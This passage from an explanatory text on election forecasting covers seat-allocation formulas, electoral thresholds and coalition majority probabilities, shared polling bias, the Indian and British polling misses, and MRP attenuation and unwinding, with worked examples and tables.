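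When turnout differs between districts, national vote share can be a misleading guide to a party's seats. In Poland in 2007 and 2011, turnout was higher where the centrist Civic Platform was strong. The extra votes raised the party's national share but did not bring those districts any extra seats. Marcinkiewicz's *When Do Past Voting Patterns Improve the Quality of Predicted Seat Allocation* compares a formula based on national vote share with a method that uses past district results, for Polish elections between 2001 and 2015. The national formula consistently overestimated Civic Platform's seats, and using past district results consistently improved only that party's forecast. For its main rival, Law and Justice, the national vote share was enough. Past district results can also mislead if voting patterns change, and by 2015 the link between turnout and party support had virtually disappeared.

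To get probabilities, a forecaster can apply the formula to every posterior draw of the national vote shares. The formula can also estimate the effect of an alliance. Two parties that merge save half a seat per district on average, because their seats are rounded down once instead of twice. But the number of votes needed per seat then rises for every party, including the merged one, which offsets part of this gain. Their net gain is (1 − their combined share)/(2m) of all seats. In Spain, two parties with a combined 40% of the vote would gain about 16 seats if they kept all their voters.

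### Why a threshold splits the forecast

Votes for parties below Germany's 5% threshold normally drop out of the calculation, which raises the seat shares of all the parties that enter.

Suppose a coalition has 43% of the vote, the parties certain to win seats (including the coalition) have 82% in total, and one more party, outside the coalition, has close to 5%.

| Small party | Votes represented in parliament | Coalition's seat share |
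|---|---|---|
| Enters with 5% | 87% | 43/87 = 49.4% |
| Misses the threshold | 82% | 43/82 = 52.4% |

If the small party has an even chance of winning seats, the coalition's average seat share is 50.9%. This average is a poor summary of the forecast because the distribution has two peaks, one near 49.4%, where the coalition falls short of a majority, and one near 52.4%, where it can govern.

Sampling error makes the peaks less distinct. If the figures come from a random poll of 2,000 people, the coalition has a majority in about 98% of the cases where the small party misses the threshold, but in only about 25% of those where it clears it. The overall probability of a majority is about 61%. A forecaster who treated either outcome for the small party as certain would get a probability far from that.

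The threshold also has exceptions that a simulation must include. In 2021 the Left won only 4.9% of the vote but received 39 seats, because winning three districts exempted it from the threshold. A forecaster may therefore have to predict the winners of a few individual districts even under a proportional system.

### The chance of a coalition majority

In KOALA, the German project that produced the "now-casts" described earlier, Bauer and colleagues take each draw from the Dirichlet posterior, remove the parties below 5%, allocate the seats under the German rules and check whether a given coalition has more than half.

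The last Forsa poll before the September 2013 election put the conservative Union at 40% and its coalition partner, the liberal FDP, at exactly 5%, the threshold for entering parliament. Three opposition parties sure of entering had 45% together. The coalition would have had half the seats if the FDP entered, but the Union alone would have been 5 points behind the opposition. The FDP entered in about half of the 10,000 draws, and the coalition won a majority in about half of those, or 2,633 draws (26% of the total). On election day the FDP missed the threshold, and the coalition lost power.

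The coalition's combined vote alone would not have revealed this risk. Earlier that summer, the coalition's probability of a majority fell from nearly 70% to under 30% within a month as the FDP slipped to 5%, though the combined share hardly changed.

Stoetzer and Orlowski, in *Estimating Coalition Majorities during Political Campaigns based on Pre-election Polls*, use a similar simulation but let older polls fade gradually. Each week they multiply the previous Dirichlet parameters by a discount factor δ and add the new respondents:

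new parameters = new respondents for each party + δ × old parameters

They estimate δ from how well each week's posterior predicts the next polls. For recent German elections, the estimates were between 0.3 and 0.4. With δ at 0.35 and 2,000 respondents a week, last week's respondents count as 700 and those from the week before as 245. The model therefore follows sudden changes quickly. It adds up respondents from different firms as if the polls were independent, whereas KOALA reduces the sample size to allow for correlation between polls.

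In each draw, Stoetzer and Orlowski drop the parties below the threshold and check whether the coalition has more than half of the remaining votes. They tested the method on German elections from 1994 to 2017. Coalitions that finished with more than 60% of the seats had a forecast probability of a majority close to 100% throughout the final year, and those that finished below 40% had a probability close to zero. For coalitions that finished within 5 points of half the seats, the average probability moved towards 50% as the election approached, whether or not they won a majority, so the method correctly showed that these contests were close but did little to predict which coalitions would win.

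Both methods produce now-casts, and neither corrects for any bias the polls share.

### Germany, February 2025

The FDP and the newly founded BSW were near the threshold before the 2025 election. The final polls put BSW between 3% and 5%, and the FDP between 4% and 5%. The most likely government was a coalition of the CDU/CSU and the SPD. INSA's last poll had those two at 29.5% and 15%, BSW at 5% and the FDP at 4.5%. The day before the election, the Belgian broadcaster BRF reported that a majority would probably require three parties if BSW entered parliament.

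The table uses the poll's vote shares for each possible outcome, counting BSW and the FDP at 5% each if they enter parliament. The probabilities assume that the poll's 2,005 respondents are a random sample.

| Parties that pass 5% | Probability | Seat share of CDU/CSU and SPD |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 43% | 52.0% |
| BSW only | 43% | 49.2% |
| FDP only | 7% | 49.2% |
| Both | 7% | 46.6% |

The coalition had about a 50% chance of a majority when the forecast also allowed for sampling error in the larger parties' shares, and nearly all the uncertainty came from the two small parties.

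Both parties missed the threshold, BSW with 4.98% of the vote. The CDU/CSU won 208 of the 630 seats and the SPD won 120, according to the Federal Returning Officer's *2025 Bundestag election* (2025). Together they had 328 seats, 12 more than they needed for a majority. They won 52.1% of the seats with 44.9% of the vote.

The Bayerische Staatszeitung reported that BSW was 9,529 votes short of the threshold. The party believed that officials had miscounted some of its votes and that it should have had 35 seats, which would have left the coalition with about 310 seats and no majority. In a decision published in November 2026, Germany's Constitutional Court rejected BSW's complaint because the party had not described any specific error that could have changed the allocation of seats.

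No poll could have settled in advance whether BSW would reach the 5% threshold. For a party at 5%, a random sample of 2,000 people has a standard error of half a percentage point, or about 250,000 votes in an election of this size. INSA's estimate of BSW's support was almost exactly right, but its rounded figure of 5% met the threshold and the actual result fell just short.

### Wales, May 2026

On 7 May 2026, Wales elected its parliament, the Senedd, entirely from party lists for the first time. Senedd Research's *Senedd election 2026* notes that the number of members also rose from 60 to 96. Sixteen new districts elected six members each by the D'Hondt rule, so forecasters had no earlier result under the same rules or boundaries.

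The table compares YouGov's final MRP seat projection with the result. It also shows the seats the pot-and-ladle formula gives with the actual national vote shares, taken from Election Polling's *Senedd Election 2026 Results*.

| Party | Votes, % | YouGov projection | Formula with actual votes | Seats won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plaid Cymru | 35.4 | 43 | 43.6 | 43 |
| Reform UK | 29.3 | 34 | 34.7 | 34 |
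| Labour | 11.1 | 12 | 8.2 | 9 |
| Conservative | 10.7 | 4 | 7.7 | 7 |
| Green | 6.7 | 2 | 1.8 | 2 |
| Liberal Democrat | 4.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

YouGov's totals were exactly right for four parties and three seats off for each of the other two, an RMSE of 1.7 seats. The formula came within one seat for every party, but it was given the actual votes, which YouGov had to predict. The formula gave the Liberal Democrats no seats because their national share was too small, so it missed the seat they won in the one district where they had enough local support.

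YouGov misjudged the two parties whose seats depended most on small differences in vote share. According to the formula, a party needed about 11% of the vote to win a seat in an average Welsh district. Labour and the Conservatives both had almost exactly that share nationally, so in many districts a percentage point or two decided whether they won a seat or none. YouGov reported that both results fell within its published ranges.

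The probability that two parties will win enough seats to govern together differs from the probability that they will do so. In 89% of YouGov's simulations, Plaid Cymru and Labour together had at least the 49 seats needed for a majority. In the election they won 52, but Plaid Cymru planned to form a minority government, according to Cambrian News' *Plaid Cymru plan minority government following seismic day in Welsh politics*.

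A small change in votes can change the seat count, as in Sir Gaerfyrddin, a district in south-west Wales. Plaid Cymru won 36,160 votes there and Reform UK 27,542, according to Carmarthenshire County Council's *Senedd Election 2026 results*, and each won three seats. Reform took the last seat because its votes divided by three (9,181) exceeded Plaid's divided by four (9,040). With 563 more votes, Plaid would have taken that seat and won the district 4–2.

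## How wrong can the polls themselves be?

Most of the calculations so far treat a poll's respondents as a random sample of voters. Real polls miss by about twice as much as random samples would, largely because the people who answer differ from the people who vote. Polls of the same election also tend to miss in the same direction, so seat forecasts are much less certain than they look.

### Errors that more interviews do not reduce

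Suppose a party's true support is p and a pollster questions n people. The typical squared error of the poll is

p(1 − p)/n + b²

The fraction is the sampling variance, which shrinks as n grows. The bias, b, is the average error over many hypothetical repetitions of the poll with the same method, and it does not depend on n. If a party has 40% support and the bias is 2 points, the typical error is 2.5 points with 1,000 respondents and 2.1 points with 4,000, and it stays above 2 points however large the sample is.

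Some bias comes from the pool of people a poll samples. Telephone polls miss people without telephones, and online panels reach only people who have signed up. A sample of adults also includes people who cannot vote. Before the 2026 state election in West Bengal, India, the Election Commission removed 2.7 million people from the voter rolls (Sen, 2026, *India's 2026 State Elections*). They were disproportionately Muslims, who usually support the party then in power, so a poll of all adults would probably have overstated that party's support.

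Unequal response is harder to correct. Suppose parties A and B are tied, but 10% of A's supporters answer the poll and only 9% of B's do. A then has 52.6% of the respondents, a lead of about 5 points, however many people the pollster contacts. Response rates of 50% and 45% would give the same false lead. A low response rate does not bias the poll if both parties' supporters are equally willing to answer.

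Weighting by type of voter doesn't remove this bias when it arises within a type. In the US polls of 2024, for example, Republicans were under-represented relative to Democrats even within Republican-leaning areas, according to the *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling* (2025) of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR). *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (2024) points out that weighting can even increase the bias, for example by giving more weight to a few unrepresentative people.

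Pollsters must also guess who will vote. Most American pollsters in 2024 assumed an electorate much like that of 2020, but turnout rose in counties that had supported Donald Trump and fell in those that had supported Joe Biden. Some voters decide after the last interview. In 2016, US state polls had an unusually large bias, and *Polling bias and undecided voter allocations* (2017) attributes a sizeable part of the increase to undecided voters.

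Some firms may adjust their figures towards those of their competitors, a practice called herding. This makes the polls agree more closely without making their average more accurate, so readers may mistake agreement for precision. American polls varied little in 2024, but AAPOR found no evidence of herding. It attributed the small variation to more firms having begun to use political variables, such as past votes, to choose and weight their samples.

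False or machine-written answers are another risk in online panels, which often pay people to take part. If 2% of answers were false and all named the same party, a party with 40% support would appear to have 41.2%. The British polling firm More in Common says in *Our 2024 Election Polling* that panel companies invest millions in keeping out bots, but it did not include false answers among the five possible causes it examined for its own error that year.

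### How large the errors have been

To separate bias from random error, researchers need several polls of the same election and its result. If the polls agree with one another but all miss the result, they share a bias. Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues (2018), in *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls*, applied this idea to 4,221 polls from the last three weeks before 608 US state-level elections between 1998 and 2014. Their model for poll i of election r is

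- poll result ~ Normal(pᵢ, σᵢ²)
- logit(pᵢ) = logit(election result) + αᵣ + βᵣtᵢ
- σᵢ² = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/nᵢ + τᵣ²

Here logit(p) is ln(p/(1 − p)). The term αᵣ is the error that all polls of an election share on election day, and βᵣ lets this error change with the time t before the vote. The extra variance τᵣ² comes from weighting and differences between firms.

The table gives errors in the Republican share of the two-party vote, in percentage points. Errors in the lead are twice as large.

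| Office | Polls | RMSE | RMSE expected from random sampling | 95% ranges containing the result | Average size of shared bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senator | 1,646 | 3.7 | 2.0 | 73% | 2.1 |
| Governor | 1,079 | 3.9 | 2.1 | 74% | 2.3 |
| President | 1,496 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 88% | 1.2 |

Across all the elections, the errors favoured neither party, so no fixed correction would have removed them. But when polls in a state were wrong about one contest, they tended to be wrong in the same direction about the others that year, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.50. Late changes of mind explain little of the error, because polls were about as accurate a month before the election as a week before. The average bias did not rise steadily, even though survey response rates fell from 36% in 1998 to 9% in 2012.

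Jennings and Wlezien (2018), in *Election Polling Errors across Time and Space*, found a similar gap in other countries. They collected 30,916 national polls from 351 elections in 45 countries, and averaged those from the final week wherever they had any. These averages missed a party's vote by a mean of 2.0 points. In the 16 countries where they knew the sample sizes, random sampling would have produced an average error of 0.7 points, but the actual error was 1.8. In legislative elections, errors were larger in countries with single-member districts (2.3 points) than in those with proportional systems (1.6 points), so polls are less accurate where seats usually respond most strongly to small changes in votes. They found no sign that polls had become less accurate since the 1940s.

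*Bias and Variance in Multiparty Election Polls* (Selb, Chen and colleagues, 2023) extends the American model to several parties and fits it to 5,240 German polls from 1994 to 2021. The average size of the election-day bias ranged from 0.9 points for the Greens to 3.2 for the CDU/CSU. The random variance was about 2.3 times what simple random sampling would give. House effects were small compared with the errors that all firms shared, such as their large overestimates of the CDU/CSU in 2005. *A Moving Target?*, a study of 794 British campaign polls from 21 elections, also finds that differences between elections account for much of the variation in polling error.

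More recent American polls have been more accurate but still shared a bias. AAPOR examined 611 polls from the last two weeks of the 2024 campaign and found that they missed the lead by an average of 3.3 points, down from 5.3 in 2020. They overstated the Democrats' lead by an average of 2.7 points, compared with 4.6 in 2020 and 3.1 in 2016. The average bias was close to zero in the 2018 and 2022 congressional elections.

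These findings make a single poll less informative. In the earlier poll of 1,000 people, party A led B by 38% to 31% and had a 99.6% chance of being ahead, assuming a standard error of 2.6 points for the lead. Doubling that error, as the American results suggest, cuts A's chance to about 91%. If all the added error is bias, polling 10,000 people instead of 1,000 would raise the chance only to about 94%.

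District estimates from a large survey need the same caution. *Survey Statistics* (2026) explains that a margin of error based only on an MRP model assumes that the model is correct and that there are no coverage, non-response or measurement errors.

### A hundred evenly balanced districts

Suppose parties A and B are level in the forecast for each of 100 districts, and the error in each forecast lead has a standard deviation of 5 points. If the errors are independent, each district is like a separate coin toss. Party A wins 50 seats on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × ½ × ½), or 5 seats.

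Now suppose the error has a common part, with a standard deviation of 3 points, that shifts all districts together, and a local part, with a standard deviation of 4 points. Each district's forecast is as uncertain as before, because √(3² + 4²) = 5. But if the common error is c points in A's favour, A's chance of winning each district is Φ(c/4).

| Common error in A's favour, points | A's expected seats |
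|---|---|
| −6 | 7 |
| −3 | 23 |
| 0 | 50 |
| 3 | 77 |
| 6 | 93 |

The standard deviation of A's seats is now about 25. The errors in any two districts have a correlation of 3²/5², or 0.36. For evenly balanced districts with correlation ρ, the covariance between winning one and winning another is arcsin(ρ)/2π, here 0.0586. Adding up the variances and covariances gives

100 × 0.25 + 100 × 99 × 0.0586 = 605

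and the square root of 605 is 24.6. A 95% range that would have run from 40 to 60 seats with independent errors now runs from roughly 7 to 93.

Having more districts hardly reduces the uncertainty in a party's share of the seats when the polls are wrong in the same direction everywhere. With 650 evenly balanced districts, the standard deviation of that share would be 2 percentage points if the errors were independent, but 24 points with the common error. Most real districts are less evenly balanced, so a common error changes the winner in fewer of them, but it still shifts the close ones in the same direction.

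The common error also has a large effect on the chance of a majority. If the forecast puts A 2 points ahead in each of the 100 districts, A has more than a 99.9% chance of winning at least 51 seats if the errors are independent, but only about a 74% chance with the common error.

### Half a million interviews in India

India's 2024 general election shows how little a huge sample can help. Exit polls predicted a landslide for the National Democratic Alliance (NDA), led by Prime Minister Narendra Modi's party, the BJP, but the alliance won 293 of the 543 seats, according to Frontline. The vote shares in the table come from The Hindu.

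| Pollster | Interviews | NDA vote, % | NDA seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axis My India | 582,574 | 47 | 361–401 |
| C-Voter | 431,182 | 45.3 | 353–383 |
| Today's Chanakya | | | 385–415 |
| CSDS-Lokniti | 19,663 | 46 | no forecast |
| Result | | 43.6 | 293 |

Axis My India interviewed more than 1,000 people per district. A random sample as large as its whole survey would have estimated the alliance's national vote share with a standard error of less than 0.1 points, but its estimate was 3.4 points too high. CSDS-Lokniti came closer with one-thirtieth as many interviews, which it conducted in people's homes after they had voted. C-Voter overstated the alliance's vote by only 1.7 points, but the middle of its seat range was 75 seats too high.

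Turnout and late changes of mind cannot explain these errors, because the respondents had already voted. Rajpurohit (2024), in *'Silence of Dalits', 'unreliable' answers*, reports that pollsters blamed the reluctance of Dalits, members of the lowest castes, to reveal their votes. The Hindu suggests that interviewers reached too few marginalised voters or did not win their trust. It also notes that 69% of Axis My India's respondents were men. This imbalance alone is unlikely to explain the error, because even without weighting, support for the alliance would have had to be about 20 points higher among men than among women to shift the estimate by 3.4 points. However, the women who agreed to talk may have differed from other women.

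Pradeep Gupta, the head of Axis My India, gave a more practical explanation. He said the firm had moved its best staff from Uttar Pradesh, which has 80 seats, to Odisha during the last three phases of voting (Zee News' *What Went Wrong With Exit Polls?*). C-Voter's founder said its vote shares had been accurate state by state, but its seat projections had failed in Uttar Pradesh, Rajasthan and West Bengal. None of the big television pollsters has disclosed how it converts votes into seats, so outsiders cannot measure how much of the error came from that step. Share prices reached a record after the exit polls and crashed when the results came in. Opposition politicians called for an investigation into possible manipulation, which Gupta denied.

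The firm KCore Analytics used AI to infer voters' preferences from their social media activity. Frontline reports that it predicted 240 to 250 seats for the BJP, which won 240, and at least 300 for the alliance. This was much closer than the exit polls, but one election is not enough to tell whether the method is reliable.

### State elections in 2026

Tamil Nadu's election in April 2026 was harder to forecast because a new party, the film star Vijay's TVK, was competing with two established alliances. The table compares the result with the exit polls listed in Rediff's *Exit polls mostly right, Axis My India nails TVK's debut* (2026) and The Week's *Assembly elections 2026* (2026). The last column gives the RMSE, calculated from the middle of each range.

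| Pollster | DMK alliance | AIADMK alliance | TVK | RMSE, seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axis My India | 92–110 | 22–32 | 98–120 | 22 |
| Kamakhya Analytics | 78–95 | 68–84 | 67–81 | 25 |
| Today's Chanakya | 114–136 | 34–56 | 52–74 | 40 |
| People's Pulse | 125–145 | 65–80 | 18–24 | 63 |
| Matrize | 122–132 | 87–100 | 10–12 | 68 |
| Result | 73 | 53 | 108 | |

Only two of the 15 ranges contained the result. Axis My India correctly predicted that TVK would come first and Kamakhya Analytics did not, but Axis My India's overall error was only slightly smaller. Errors also arose before votes were converted into seats. Another firm, Vote Vibe, put TVK at 15.8% of the vote, according to South First's *Half a hit and all misses* (2026), but the party won 35%.

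Pollsters did better in Assam, where all eight firms listed by Rediff and The Week correctly predicted a majority for the BJP's alliance. Sen reports that the alliance won 92 of the 126 seats, which was within seven of the firms' ranges. Other counts put the total at 102, apparently because they include another ally, and none of the ranges reached that number. In Kerala, most firms predicted the right winner but underestimated how many seats it would win. The Congress-led alliance won 97 of the 140 seats, and the highest published range ended at 94.

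Axis My India withheld its exit poll for West Bengal because 70–80% of the people it approached refused to speak (Nair 2026, *'People Not Ready To Talk'*). The firm's Pradeep Gupta blamed the refusals on an atmosphere of fear. Withholding an unreliable poll is reasonable, but if firms publish only when enough people respond, their record will make polling look easier than it is.

### Correcting for unequal response

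A forecaster can use one election's result to measure how unrepresentative a survey was, then remove that bias at the next election. David Metrick and Harper Wang tested this in *Correcting for Differential Nonresponse Using Past Election Data*, using a large academic survey of the US presidential elections of 2020 and 2024. The median congressional district had 62 respondents in 2020 and 50 in 2024.

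Republican voters were in the 2020 sample at only 0.6 times the odds of Democratic voters. In a tied district, they would have made up 37.5% of the respondents. The survey's own weights accounted for about 62% of this imbalance, measured in log-odds. MRP without those weights understated the Republican share by 16 to 18 points on average, and by more in Republican strongholds. Metrick and Wang therefore shifted and stretched the district estimates:

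logit(corrected share) = (logit(MRP estimate) − b) / (1 − λ)

The shift b corrects the overall level, and λ corrects attenuation by spreading the district estimates further apart. The values that best fitted the 2020 results were b = −0.752 and λ = 0.275. For example, an MRP estimate of 35% has a logit of −0.62. Subtracting b gives 0.13, dividing by 1 − λ = 0.725 gives 0.18, and converting back gives a Republican share of 55%. An estimate of 20% becomes 29%.

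Metrick and Wang then applied the same two values to 2024. The corrected estimates had an RMSE of 4.1 points, and their 95% ranges contained the result in 98.2% of the 436 districts. A similar correction made in percentages instead of log-odds had an RMSE of 5.8 points and 91.5% coverage. The log-odds correction still left the Republican share 1.6 points too low on average, because the shift from 2020 was too small for 2024. Correcting each type of voter separately did not improve the results.

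This was not a true forecast, because the researchers used only respondents whom official records later showed to have voted, and they adjusted turnout to the number of votes actually cast. The 2020 results alone might also have been a better guide to 2024, since the median swing was only 2.2 points in the districts whose results fell within the corrected ranges.

*The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) applies a correction from past elections to state estimates for 2024, and this halved their RMSE. The study also calculates the effective sample size, the size of the random sample that would have had the same typical error. For n respondents out of N voters, it is approximately

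n / (N × ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation, across all voters, between answering the survey and supporting the candidate. If 4,000 of 10 million voters answer and ρ is only 0.005, the effective sample size is 16. For the same n and ρ, it is smaller in a larger state. In the biggest states, the effective sample was more than 99% smaller than the actual one.

Both corrections assume that the bias will be similar next time. That assumption failed for American polls as a whole in 2022, when they overstated the Republicans' lead by 0.6 points. A forecaster who had corrected for the 4.6-point Democratic bias of 2020 would have increased the error to 5.2 points. Selb and colleagues found little consistency in which parties the German polls overstated.

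Metrick and Wang's correction also covers only two parties. With more parties, a forecaster would need a separate shift for each log-ratio, and could not estimate that shift for a new party like TVK.

### What British firms blamed for overstating Labour

Nearly every British pollster overstated Labour in 2024. The British Polling Council's *The 2024 General Election* collects the firms' own reviews, including Survation's separate reviews of its telephone polls and its seat model. The firms agreed that some voters had left Labour late in the campaign, but disagreed about how many.

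YouGov questioned respondents again after the election and found that Labour's support had continued to fall after its last poll. Its samples also contained too few non-voters. They had the wrong balance of loyal Conservatives and defectors, possibly because the Brexit Party, the forerunner of Reform UK, had not stood in many districts in 2019, which made past votes a poor guide to who might switch to Reform UK. YouGov now predicts turnout from demographics alone, without asking people how likely they are to vote. It has also divided its ethnic categories more finely, for example by separating voters of Indian ethnicity from those of Pakistani or Bangladeshi ethnicity.

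More in Common's final poll put Labour at 39%, 4 points too high. The firm attributed about 1 point to late changes of mind. Its Muslim respondents were also unrepresentative, probably because online panels include too few people born abroad. But even if half the Muslims it counted as Labour voters had backed independents, this would have explained only 1 more point. The firm suspects that the rest may come from the kind of people who join panels, but could not prove it. It has begun working with panel companies to recruit more representative Muslim respondents.

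Focaldata's *Review into our performance at the 2024 UK general election* (2025) recalculated the company's final, unpublished poll with different methods. Each row of the table adds one change.

| Method | Labour, % |
|---|---|
| Respondents' stated likelihood of voting | 41.1 |
| Turnout model based on past voting records | 40.1 |
| Weighting by recalled 2019 vote | 39.3 |
| Weighting by political interest | 38.2 |
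| Adjusting for the late swing that YouGov measured | about 36 |

Focaldata had already used the turnout model in 2024. It did not weight by past vote then, because it feared that people would misremember how they had voted, and it now considers that a mistake. People highly engaged in politics were more likely both to answer polls and to support Labour, so the firm now also weights by political interest. It takes its targets from the British Election Study, an academic survey with a high response rate, and adjusts them further because even that survey probably reaches too many politically engaged people.

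Without the adjustment for late swing, the new weights would have moved Focaldata from seventh to second in accuracy among 20 companies. This is weak evidence that the weights will work next time, because the firm chose them after seeing the result. The size of the late swing is also uncertain. YouGov estimated from its interviews that Labour lost 2.4 points to it, more than twice More in Common's estimate, and some people may have misreported their votes after the election.

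British pollsters warn readers about errors beyond sampling. Under the British Polling Council's rules, More in Common states with its polls that, judging by past elections, a party's true support has a 9 in 10 chance of being within 4 points of the estimate. For a party at 39% in a random sample of 2,000 people, the equivalent range from sampling error alone would be only 1.8 points either side.

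## Why did forecasts of the 2024 British election differ by so many seats?

Thirteen models forecast the winner of every British district in the July 2024 election. All predicted a large Labour majority, but the highest forecast of Labour's seats exceeded the lowest by almost 100. Labour won 411 seats. The models differed modestly in their national vote shares and much more in how they spread the Conservatives' losses across districts. Models that placed most of those losses in Conservative strongholds predicted far fewer Conservative seats for the same national vote.

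The table compares nine of the forecasts. The Labour totals come from Rosenbaum's *Election prediction models*, and the scores from an independent leaderboard, *Evaluating Predictions for the General Election*. The last column is out of 631 districts.

| Forecast | Labour seats | RMSE of seat totals | Districts called correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain Predicts | 418 | 7.4 | 551 |
| More in Common | 430 | 10.4 | 548 |
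| YouGov | 431 | 10.2 | 573 |
| The Economist | 433 | 11.2 | 555 |
| Focaldata | 444 | 14.9 | 551 |
| Ipsos | 453 | 19.4 | 538 |
| We Think | 465 | 26.9 | 497 |
| Survation | 470 | 34.6 | 531 |
| Savanta | 516 | 45.0 | 497 |

Britain Predicts, a New Statesman model that combines other firms' polls, came closest on seat totals but predicted the wrong winner in 80 districts. Rosenbaum reports that it wrongly predicted Labour wins in 33 districts and Labour losses in 26, so its Labour total was only 7 too high. YouGov's forecast overstated Labour's total by 20 seats but had the most districts correct. Britain Predicts had a lower RMSE than the broadcasters' exit poll (9.9), and YouGov's forecast was correct in 21 more districts than the exit poll.

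YouGov (2024) reported a success rate of 92%, while the leaderboard lists 90.8%. The difference probably comes from ten districts that YouGov forecast as ties. Rosenbaum counts 58 errors if every tie is an error and 53 under a more lenient rule, which would make the success rate about 92%. Survation's score is also uncertain. Its final seat totals imply an RMSE of about 29, so the leaderboard may have used an earlier version of the forecast.

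Savanta interviewed people in the middle of the campaign, so its forecast missed Labour's later decline. But timing explains only part of the spread. The British Polling Council's *The performance of the polls in the 2024 general election* lists seven MRP forecasts whose interviews continued into the last five days of the campaign. They gave Labour between 420 and 470 seats and the Conservatives, who won 121, between 68 and 126.

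In 245 districts, at least one of the 13 models picked the wrong winner, and in 12 of those, all of them did. Several of those 12 had independent candidates who appealed largely to Muslim voters. The Conservatives increased their majority in Harrow East, which has a large Hindu population, but only YouGov had predicted they would hold it. Rosenbaum suggests that the models may have given too little weight to religion, as distinct from ethnicity.

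### How attenuation steepens a party's losses

An MRP model estimates each district's vote partly from data on other districts, which pulls its estimates for unusual districts towards the average. This error, called attenuation, is roughly proportional to the difference between a party's true share in an area and its average share, according to *PoSSUM* (2025), which describes a way of polling social media users with AI models. The model therefore underestimates the party in its strongholds and overestimates it where it is weak. If the party is losing support, the forecast will exaggerate its losses in the strongholds.

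A simple formula shows the effect:

new share = new average + slope × (old share − old average)

Under uniform swing the slope is 1, because the gaps between districts' vote shares don't change. Under proportional swing the slope is the fraction of its vote that the party keeps. If a party's average vote share falls from 40% to 20%, the slope is 0.5. If a model then shrinks every district's distance from the average by a fifth, the slope also falls by a fifth, to 0.4.

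| Previous share, % | Slope 1 (uniform) | Slope 0.5 (proportional) | Slope 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 30 | 28 |
| 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 20 | 0 | 10 | 12 |
| 5 | −15 | 2.5 | 6 |

In the last column, the party gains votes in its weakest district even though it has lost half its support nationally. A forecast like this is a warning sign. If a forecast shows proportional losses, however, a forecaster cannot tell from the projected shares alone whether the voters or the model made them proportional. If the true swing were uniform and the model halved the differences between districts, the forecast would match the middle column exactly.

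MRP models also tend towards proportional swing because they rely on how people voted last time. Fisher and Dibden (2024), in *Breaking the swingometer*, point out that such a model in effect contains a table of how many of each party's former voters have stayed or moved. If it estimates that half of former Conservatives have left, and the survey is too small to show how this fraction varies by district, the model will cut the Conservative vote by half in every district. *PoSSUM* recommends letting the effect of past vote vary by area, so that estimates for extreme areas can move further from the average.

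New boundaries made the problem harder in 2024. Only about 80 districts were unchanged, according to YouGov's *Is this your prediction for the election?*, so past results had to be estimated for the rest. Random errors in those estimates would make past strength look less important than it was and further shrink the forecast differences between districts.

Forecasts had to depart somewhat from uniform swing, because in late June the polls had the Conservatives down 24 points since 2019, and Fisher and Dibden counted 102 districts where the party had started with less than that. But the necessary departure was small. Hanretty (2024), in *Why wait for Survation?*, calculated that a uniform fall of 20 points would produce negative Conservative shares in almost 90 districts. These negative votes would total nearly 350,000, or about 1% of the national vote, so the party would have to lose only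 about one point more in the other districts to offset them. The much steeper losses in many forecasts had to come from the survey answers or from the model.

### Slopes in four models

In mid-June, Focaldata's *Bi_Focal #17* (2024) compared the slopes of Conservative losses in the four MRP forecasts published so far in the campaign. It also plotted the slopes of major parties' losses at elections since 1974. Swings were close to uniform when a party lost few votes and became more proportional as losses grew. The Conservatives' losses in 1997 were about halfway between the two patterns, and Labour's collapse in Scotland in 2015 was fully proportional.

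YouGov and Electoral Calculus were fairly close to this historical trend. In More in Common's and Survation's forecasts, Conservative losses were steeper than proportional, so the party gained votes in some of its weakest districts. Survation's slope was outside the range for any of the three main parties, even in individual regions. Its forecast was also unusually flat across the Conservatives' best districts. After adjusting for differences in the national vote, Focaldata found that the Conservatives' best district in Survation's forecast would have ranked only about 54th if the country had voted as it did in the May 2024 local elections.

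Focaldata then recalculated the number of Conservative seats with other slopes, keeping each model's national vote share.

| Model | Published seats | With proportional swing | With the slope of the local elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survation | 51 | 115 | 145 |
| More in Common | 180 | 196 | 213 |
| YouGov | 140 | 96 | 130 |
| Electoral Calculus | 72 | 44 | 84 |

Changing the slope nearly tripled Survation's total of Conservative seats, but the four models still disagreed when they all used the same slope. With the slope of the local elections, More in Common's model gave the Conservatives 129 more seats than Electoral Calculus's did, because it had a higher national Conservative vote.

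The published forecasts of those two companies had similar slopes, but only More in Common's losses were steeper than proportional. This is possible because the proportional slope depends on how much of its vote a party keeps. A slope of 0.5 is proportional for a party that keeps half its vote, but steeper than proportional for one that keeps 60%.

By late June seven companies had published MRP forecasts, with Conservative totals from 53 to 155 seats. Patrick English, who led YouGov's modelling team, attributed much of the difference to how proportional they expected the swing to be. In *How the proportionality of swing can turn a big Conservative defeat* (2024), he estimated that a more uniform swing would leave Labour closer to 400 seats than 450 with no change in the national vote. If the swing were as proportional as in 1945, the Conservatives might win only 50. He advised readers to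 treat the whole range of forecasts as plausible.

### Unwinding the estimates

YouGov's *Our latest UK general election 2024 MRP projects a 154 seat majority* (April 2024) announced an adjustment for attenuation, which the company called "unwinding". The algorithm uses past elections to estimate how widely each party's vote share usually varies between districts. It then refits the district shares in the model's posterior distribution so that they vary by a similar amount.

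In a simplified example, a model puts a party at 28, 20 and 12% in three districts of equal size, and past elections suggest that the distances from the average should be a quarter larger. Unwinding would change the shares to 30, 20 and 10%. The average stays at 20% and the districts stay in the same order, but the party has a better chance of holding its strongest district.

Unwinding made YouGov's projected swing less proportional, but not uniform. In the April forecast, the Conservatives still fell by 24 points in South Devon but only 3 in Liverpool Riverside, where they had few votes to lose.

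Focaldata (2024) used a similar adjustment and published its final forecast with and without it. The survey and the national vote shares were the same in both versions.

| Party | Without unwinding | With unwinding | Seats won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 476 | 444 | 411 |
| Conservative | 68 | 108 | 121 |
| Liberal Democrat | 62 | 57 | 72 |
| SNP | 17 | 15 | 9 |
| Reform UK | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Green | 2 | 1 | 4 |
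| Plaid Cymru | 2 | 2 | 4 |

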